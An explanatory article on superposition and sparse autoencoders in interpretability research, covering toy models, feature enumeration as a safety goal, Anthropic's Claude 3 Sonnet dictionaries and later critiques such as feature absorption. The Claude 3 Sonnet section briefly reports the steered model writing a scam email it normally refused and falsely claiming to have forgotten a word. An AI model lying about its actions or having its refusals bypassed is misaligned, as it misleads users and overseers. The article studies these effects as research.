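# Superposition and polysemantic neurons: the attempt to read a neural network's features one by one

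## How the problem was posed in 2022

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed it to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. These neurons are an obstacle to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations. The idea of superposition came up in 2020 in work on image classifiers. In September 2022, a group led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic produced superposition in very small networks. That November, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, described what it would mean to solve superposition.

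### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a text, into a series of lists of numbers, one list per layer. The numbers a layer produces on a given input are its activations. They form a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a vector called the residual stream runs from layer to layer, and each block of the network takes input from it and adds its result to it. Some of these blocks are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), and the units in an MLP's hidden layer are its neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to it, which gives a single number. The simplest common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units of older image networks work in much the same way,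 and the first well-studied examples come from those networks.

Reading a network would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1 and found many that seemed to do so, including detectors for curves and for dog heads. They also found a neuron, numbered 4e:55, that fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was responding to some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, they used feature visualisation, which generates images that excite a neuron strongly. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which had nothing in common.

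Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues wanted to explain networks through circuits, which are small groups of features and the weights that link them. A weight between a wheel detector and a car detector has a clear meaning. But if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually.

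In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but the term has been hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, was too broad because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They also found it too narrow to count only properties that humans understand, since a network that predicts protein structures may rely on chemistry that no one has described. They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

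Most work also assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and is active with strength x₁, and feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, the layer holds the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. The best-known evidence for the assumption is word-vector arithmetic, in which the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". The design of the network also supports the assumption, because a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum and can therefore pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step.

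A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with m. Olah and colleagues suggested that networks exploit this. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is instead spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together at the same place, later layers can still distinguish them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, though later researchers have interpreted these early vision examples differently. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea to an earlier suggestion by Arora and colleagues that the vector for a word with several senses is a superposition of one vector for each sense.

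### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with feature A along the axis of neuron 1 and feature B along the axis of neuron 2. Each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, A becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's activation now changes when either feature is active, so each neuron looks polysemantic when examined alone. But the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating the activation vector back by 45 degrees gives the exact value of each feature.

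In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for defining superposition in terms of directions, without reference to neurons. On the definition they adopt, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of some other feature in the set, and a single decoder can still recover all of them to within a stated error. A decoder is any function that takes the activations and returns an estimate of each feature. The distinction between superposition and misalignment with the neurons matters in practice because the right rotation can make every neuron respond to a single feature if the features are only misaligned, but not if there are more features than dimensions.

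Features in an MLP might line up with neurons because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special and gives training some incentive to use them. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate every vector in it, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a network with identical behaviour. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate of the residual stream is interpretable, although features can be in superposition there too.

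### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case of superposition in a few lines of arithmetic. Two features, A and B, are each on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently. A one-dimensional layer stores A as +1 and B as −1, so it holds the single number h = A − B. A ReLU reader estimates A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). A linear reader can only multiply h by a constant and add a constant, and its best estimate of A is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, the estimates of A are as follows.

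| Features on | Probability | h | True value of A | ReLU reader | Best linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU reader errs only when both features are on, which happens with probability p². The features then cancel, leaving the layer with the same value as when both are off. Readers are usually scored by R², the share of a feature's variance that they account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the ReLU reader, R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The linear reader's R² is 0.5 for every p. Its estimates must lie on a straight line, so its estimate of A cannot rise when A is on without also falling below zero when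 B is on.

With sharing, the total squared error over both features is 2p² = 0.005. If the layer instead stores A exactly and B is always read as 0, the error is p = 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. If B is read as its average instead of 0, the error without sharing falls to p(1 − p) = 0.0475, and sharing is better when p is below one third. This example contains most of what matters in the larger cases. Superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning active on few inputs, and when the readout is non-linear. The drawback is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions.

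### The toy models

The arithmetic shows that such a code would be useful, but it leaves open whether training finds it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the n features into m dimensions, h = Wx, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

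x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the weighted squared error, the sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers trained a version without the ReLU as a control.

The control never used superposition. It learned the m most important features and ignored the rest, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. Given five dense features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network behaved like the control, giving the two most important features a dimension each and ignoring the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two antipodal pairs (exactly opposite directions, like the +1 and −1 above). At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions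 arranged in a pentagon.

The loss function explains the pattern. For the linear control, it has two terms. One falls as the network represents more features, and the other penalises every pair of overlapping directions in proportion to the square of the overlap. In a linear network, the penalty always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. The ReLU changes this balance for inputs with a single active feature, which make up most of the non-empty inputs when features are very sparse. A negative overlap then adds no loss, because it pushes the estimate of an absent feature below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps as well. In a pentagon, each direction has a negative overlap with the two far corners (a cosine of −0.81) and a small positive one with its two neighbours (0.31), so little penalty remains.

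Superposition fails when several features are active together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish the input from one with no active features. Trained networks partly avoid this problem. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, the networks tended to give those features directions at right angles and let features that never occurred together interfere.

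The change from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. To study this, the researchers trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how often the features were active and how important the second was relative to the first. In most settings, the network did not represent the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions as an antipodal pair. The loss of each arrangement changes smoothly with sparsity, but the best arrangement switches suddenly where two loss curves cross, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change in physics. However, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved this case exactly (leaving out the biases) and found that part of the boundary is gradual. He also found a further arrangement in which the two directions are similar instead of opposite. In larger networks, with 400 equally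 important features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and other regular figures. The researchers suspected that this geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

The networks described so far only stored features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. They gave a 40-neuron network 100 features of decreasing importance. When the features were dense, every neuron served one feature. When each feature was active on 1% of inputs, the neurons for the most important features still served one feature each, while others became polysemantic. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. With sparse features, the network computed approximate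 absolute values for more features than its neurons could handle separately.

The researchers could follow how one such network worked. A neuron took in feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and passed its output on to the estimates of the two features with weights ½ and 2. Suppose feature 2 is −1 and feature 1 is absent. The neuron puts out ½, so the estimate for feature 2 is a correct 1 and the estimate for feature 1 is off by only ¼. If instead feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is absent, the estimate for feature 1 is correct, but the estimate for feature 2 is 4 instead of 0. Another neuron corrects this error by strongly suppressing the output for feature 2 in just that case, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

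Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI soon reproduced the basic toy-model results, so those findings are solid, although the Redwood group noted that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. In 2022 the evidence that the findings carry over to large networks was indirect. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that real layers, like their toy layers, often mix neurons that respond to a single feature with polysemantic ones, and that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. They also wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise. The toy models start from a known list of independent, sparse features, and researchers have no such list for a real network.

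Later work has made estimates of how much a layer can hold more precise. Suppose that at most k of the n features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, proved that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k², times a logarithmic factor, to read every such combination correctly. Sparse optimisation, a slower search for the few features that fit the activations, needs only about k log(n/k). Adding a ReLU and a bias to the linear map hardly helps. This is consistent with the two-feature example, because the theorem concerns the worst combination and the example an average over inputs. For typical combinations and randomly drawn directions, Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, showed that about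 k log n dimensions are enough even for a linear map.

### What would count as a solution

Conjecture published *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a post by Sharkey, Black and Millidge, on 16 November 2022. It summarised discussions among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, with the warning that it might not represent all of their views accurately. Its first theme was "solving superposition", which it defined as being able to enumerate all the features that a network represents, including those in superposition. A complete list would allow researchers to make statements such as "For all features in the neural network, none violate rule X".

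A full list of a network's features would in principle cover dangers that nobody had thought of, whereas testing the network's behaviour covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. According to the post, researchers at Anthropic hoped for "enumerative safety" on this basis. They might look for anything unexpected and worrying by checking random samples of the features or by exhaustively investigating the safety-critical parts of a network.

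A list of features would not settle much by itself. A network that models the world well must represent deception, if only to understand novels and news reports, so finding a deception feature proves little. Elhage and colleagues made this point in a footnote, where they had in mind the claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Conjecture's criterion has a similar, more ambitious form, that no features with one property participate in circuits that violate another. Such claims require an understanding of weights as well as features. The features must be listed first, because one can interpret a weight only after learning what it connects.

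For ways to get there, the post took over three strategies from Elhage and colleagues, who had set out the difficulties of each.

One approach is to build models without superposition. This is easy in the toy networks, where a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. In a language model the increase could be large, because superposition lets the network represent a great many extremely rare features, such as knowledge of a minor public figure who may come up less than once in a million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Elhage and colleagues saw some promise in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a fraction of their neurons on each input and can therefore have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer trained toy models that were fully monosemantic and found that, at least in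 some limits, this may not increase the loss.

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and find a sparse overcomplete basis afterwards. This is a set of directions that outnumber the dimensions, chosen so that each activation vector is a sum of just a few of them. Mathematicians call this task sparse coding, and the sparse autoencoder became the main tool for it. The model's performance does not suffer, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for. The problem is also very large. Elhage and colleagues imagined breaking down a table of activations for millions of neurons and billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times more directions than there are neurons.

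Hybrid approaches change the model somewhat, so that it has less superposition or a more tractable kind, and then search for the basis. In theory, reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss. If training has found the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, the loss curve is flat at that point.

Several organisations were pursuing these strategies by November 2022, but Conjecture reported a range of views on how central and how tractable the problem of superposition was. Conjecture also warned that the field had been blaming superposition for rather a lot, and that solving it would probably not solve interpretability. One worry was that networks might represent some features non-linearly. A network might use the same direction for different features and distinguish them by the length of the vector, so that an interpretation that holds at one length fails at another.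 Someone who examined only the linear features of such a network could wrongly conclude that it was safe. Elhage and colleagues' intuition was that networks would mostly avoid such codes because they are inefficient. Networks may also represent features in ways that researchers do not yet know how to recognise.

Researchers disagreed more deeply about how messy networks are. Some expected clearly identifiable features and circuits. The view at the other extreme was that networks learn complicated compressions of dense correlations in the world, which do not reduce to features that humans can understand. Most placed large transformers somewhere between. The criterion of enumerating all features assumes that a definite list of them exists, so it makes less sense the messier a network is. According to the post, researchers who lean towards the messy view might put less effort into particular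 features and more into higher-level causal models of the network's behaviour.

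## Sparse autoencoders, from toy data to Claude 3 Sonnet (December 2022 to 2024)

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the activations of a finished model to find a sparse overcomplete basis for them. Conjecture tried the method on artificial data in December 2022, and by May 2024 Anthropic had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The units of a sparse autoencoder are called latents. It learns one direction for each latent, and these directions form its dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", but a latent may not match a feature that the model itself represents.

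### The method

Researchers first run the model on a large body of text and record the activation vector x of one layer at every token. The encoder turns each vector into a list of latent values:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

W has one row per latent, b is a list of biases, and there are more latents than x has dimensions, often many times more. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually with a constant vector c added:

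x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the recorded vectors:

‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on active latents, and the researchers choose its weight, λ. They don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should find. To interpret a latent after training, people (or another language model) look at the texts on which it is active and try to identify what those texts have in common.

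The penalty depends on the sum of the latents, not on how many are active, but it still tends to leave few of them active. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild the vector (0.71, 0.71) from the last direction alone, with a latent value of 1, or from the other two, with values of 0.71 each. Both reconstructions are exact, but the latents sum to 1 in the first case and 1.42 in the second, so the penalty is lower when only one latent is active. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latents small and the directions long.

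If λ is too small, the autoencoder can rebuild the activations accurately without finding any features. With no penalty, a dictionary of each neuron's axis and its opposite would rebuild every vector perfectly and reveal nothing new. If λ is too large, weakly active features disappear. For a single latent whose correct value is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 1, z is 1.5. Even a well-chosen λ therefore makes the active latents too small, an error researchers call shrinkage.

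### Recovering known features

To test whether a low loss would lead to the right directions, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They described the results in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and each data point was a sum of about five of them, with random strengths. To make the data more like a real network's, some features were much more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

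Their score was the mean maximum cosine similarity. For each true feature, they found the closest dictionary direction and took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the directions are identical. They then averaged these cosines over all the true features. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score only about 0.2 in this space. The trained autoencoders recovered the true features almost completely when λ was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3 and the dictionary had one to eight times as many latents as there were true features. The score measures whether the dictionary contains every true feature, but it doesn't penalize extra latents that match none of them, which a reliable list of features would need to exclude.

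In a real network there are no known features to compare with, so the researchers looked for other signs that λ and the dictionary size were right. One sign was dead latents, which are never active on any input. In the toy data, almost none appeared until the dictionary had more latents than there were true features. Another was a range of λ over which both parts of the loss stayed roughly constant. A third was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The researchers reasoned that two dictionaries that agree have probably both found the true features, because there are many ways to be wrong and two dictionaries are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. On the toy data, all three signs pointed to roughly the right settings.

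Success on toy data depends on how the data are made. The penalty that favours one latent over two also rewards merging features that often occur together. If two features at right angles are both active with strength 1, the values of two separate latents sum to 2, while a single latent for the combination needs a value of only 1.41. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained autoencoders on toy networks with two hidden dimensions and got such combinations instead of the true features at every λ they tried. Their features were active on about half of all inputs, far more often than researchers expect of most language model features. Researchers still test autoencoders on artificial data, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides larger and more realistic datasets.

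### First attempts on language models

Conjecture's team also tried the method on a six-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, with 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The results differed considerably from those on the toy data. No dead latents appeared in the main layer they reported on, even with the largest dictionaries, which suggested very tentatively that the model had more than 100,000 features. The loss did not clearly indicate the right dictionary size, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. Possible explanations were that the dictionaries were too small, the training was too short, real activations were noisier, or the model had no consistent feature directions at all. The researchers also warned that the method might take more compute than training the model itself.

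Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000, which many readers had taken too seriously, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. In a comment on Conjecture's report, he also admitted that the team had mistakenly divided the penalty in the loss by the number of latents. This weakened the penalty as the dictionary grew and made good settings harder to find.

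In April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge presented slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, on a much smaller model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons in the layer they studied. They also gave the toy data eight times as many features as dimensions, up from twice as many. The results from the toy data and the model now looked much more alike, and they estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label. One latent was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another on the first 9 in dates such as 1995. But of 31 latents picked at random, they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded both to "Eqs" (equations) and to parts of words about the brain.

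An outside group reproduced the toy results in June 2023 and published its code, because Conjecture's code was proprietary. Trenton Bricken had also reproduced them at Anthropic, where a team was already working on similar methods. The basic finding is therefore solid for this kind of toy data.

Two larger studies of language models followed that autumn. Sharkey supervised the first, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which came out as a preprint in September 2023. The researchers scored the latents by automated interpretability, in which one language model writes an explanation of a unit and then uses it to predict when the unit will be active. For one chosen task, the latents let them locate the relevant parts of the computation more precisely than other methods did. They concluded that a scalable method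 that needs no labelled data can resolve superposition in language models.

### A transformer with 512 neurons

The other study was Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) began by explaining why they had given up on building models without superposition. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

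A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, to represent four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Language models are trained to minimize this kind of loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not make them fully monosemantic.

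The researchers turned instead to one of the simplest language models that nobody could yet explain, a transformer with one attention block and one MLP block of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. They chose an autoencoder over more powerful sparse coding methods partly because it could handle so much data. They also worried that a more powerful method might extract information that the model's own layers could not use.

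The latent they followed in most detail responded to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activated it, 81% were in Arabic script, and this share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. The latent did not activate on all Arabic text. In the random examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another latent activated instead.

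A latent could reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations and found that the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they set latents to high values, the model produced text that matched their interpretations of those latents. No single neuron responded only to Arabic script, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random start, its dictionary also had a latent for Arabic script, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

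These were easy examples, chosen because a computer can recognise Arabic letters. To judge typical latents, the researcher Adam Jermyn rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in the examples that activate them most. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small, at 162 latents and neurons, and the only rater was a member of the team. Automated tests also favoured latents, but by less. Given a written explanation of a latent, Anthropic's language model Claude was right 74% of the time about which output tokens the latent made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

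Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the MLP's contribution the dictionary captured. They replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and compared how much the model's predictions worsened with the effect of removing the MLP's output altogether. The dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. As a control, they trained an autoencoder on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights, and could make little sense of its latents apart from those for single tokens. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that the usual quality scores were broadly similar for random and trained transformers.

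Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries replaced a latent from a smaller dictionary with several more specific ones, and they called this feature splitting. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. Feature splitting is a problem for the idea that only one dictionary is right, and for Conjecture's criterion of listing all the features, because the entries on the list depend on how many latents researchers allow.

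### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer contains little knowledge of the world, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, because it is smaller than the MLP layers and they expected to find abstract features there.

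| Latents | Share never active in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million working latents.

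Many of the latents were more abstract than those in the small transformer. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another was active on many kinds of mistakes in code, in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Of the latents that the researchers checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

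The best-known results came from steering, or fixing a latent at an unusual value while the model runs. When the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge. When they set a latent for addition to five times its maximum, Claude said that a function that multiplied 1 and 2 would return 3, and explained that the function added its inputs. Raising a latent for scam emails made Claude write a scam email that it normally refused to write. When asked to forget a word, Claude falsely claimed to have done so, but it answered accurately when the researchers raised a latent for openness and honesty.

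This is good evidence that the latents are connected to the model's behaviour. The researchers interpreted each latent from texts where it was active, then changed its value on texts where it was not, and the effects usually fitted the interpretation. But values of five or ten times the maximum never occur in normal use, so steering is weaker evidence of what a latent ordinarily does.

To measure how much each latent affected Claude's answer, Templeton and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time. They gave Claude a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which is Sacramento. The five latents with the largest effect on the answer stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they changed the sentence to be about the team's biggest rival, the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect,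 as one would expect. They admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked, and that for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps. They also found latents related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but stressed that they had not shown any of these to be useful for safety.

Other companies confirmed that the method scales. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. The autoencoder kept only a fixed number of the most active latents on each token, which controls sparsity directly and avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, so that outside researchers could use them.

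### How much was missing

The three Claude dictionaries also gave a rough sense of how far the method was from listing every feature. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, which split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Other latents in the larger dictionaries, such as a group for earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest. Claude could name every London borough and many individual streets when asked, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

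Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it came up. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary with N working latents had a 50% chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working latents. A combination of latents could still represent a concept that had none of its own. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" could together represent New York City. But someone searching the dictionary for a rare and dangerous concept could easily miss it.

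Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that there were orders of magnitude more features than they had found, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computation than training Claude had. They had no estimate of how many features there were, no way to tell when a list was complete, and some doubt about whether a complete list was the right way to think about the problem.

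## Tests of whether the learned features are the network's own (2024 to 2026)

By mid-2024, researchers could train dictionaries with millions of latents, but they did not know how many of them matched features that the model itself represents. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A simple classifier can establish a claim near the bottom, such as that the activations contain some piece of information. To establish a claim near the top, such as that a feature explains part of the network's computation, researchers must change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups found that dictionaries with good scores could still be wrong or incomplete. Others replied that many of the faults came from how researchers had trained and used the dictionaries.

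### Absorption

The penalty on active latents can favour a wrong dictionary even on ideal data. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A is for Absorption* for hierarchical features, where a child feature is active only when its parent is. For example, a feature for the word "short" is active only when the feature for "begins with S" is active.

Let f₁ be the direction of the parent and f₂ that of the child, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An ideal autoencoder has one latent for each. Chanin and colleagues compared it with a family of alternatives, controlled by a number δ between 0 and 1. In these, the parent's latent drops by δ whenever the child is active, and the child's latent makes up for it by adding δ times the parent's direction to the reconstruction. When both features are active with strength 1, the parent's latent is 1 − δ and the child's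 is 1, so the rebuilt vector is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. If both features are active with probability p₁₁, and the parent alone with probability p₁₀, the average sum of the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The penalty is proportional to this sum, which falls as δ rises. With p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.3, it drops from 0.5 to 0.4 as δ goes from 0 to 1. At δ = 1, the parent's latent is zero whenever the child is active. This calculation lets the child's learned direction grow longer than 1. If all directions must have length 1, the child's latent rises to 1.41 and the sum at δ = 1 is 0.44, still below 0.5. Chanin and colleagues call the effect absorption. In a toy dataset with four features, their autoencoder recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the parent's latent was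 zero whenever the child was active, as the calculation predicts.

The researchers looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent appeared to detect tokens that begin with S, but it was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. The researchers had found the S direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The "short" latent's direction had only a small component along the S direction, but the latent was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of the S direction as the S latent usually did. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, but this no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from the latent.

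They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone searching a dictionary for dangerous features. A person who interprets a latent from the texts that activate it does not see the texts it misses, so a latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception without the person noticing.

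Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more hopeful account, in which the parent's latent disappears in medium-sized dictionaries and returns in large ones. They trained dictionaries on two text-embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector. One latent for the initial letter "a" caught 96% of the cases beginning with "ab" in a dictionary of 512 latents, but the corresponding figure was 24% with 2,048 latents and 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per input as the largest ones, which suggests that the limit on active latents was too strict.

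Widening the dictionary should not by itself prevent absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' calculation, the dictionary has room for both features, yet the penalty is still lower when a latent stays inactive. Peng and colleagues' theory assumes a limit on active latents that matches the true number of active features, so the autoencoder gains nothing by using fewer. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a boundary, in terms of the number of active latents, that predicts when absorption begins on synthetic data. In a real network, however, nobody knows the right number of active latents.

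### Dictionary size and random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries approach a single right list of features as they grow. They mainly compared eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

Researchers inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one to see what the larger one adds. Some insertions made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was then counted twice. Others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary had missed entirely. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

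The larger dictionaries also contained latents that combined simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square, or nine latents, one for each combination. The second option needs only one active latent per object, so the penalty favours it once the dictionary has room. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance of the directions.

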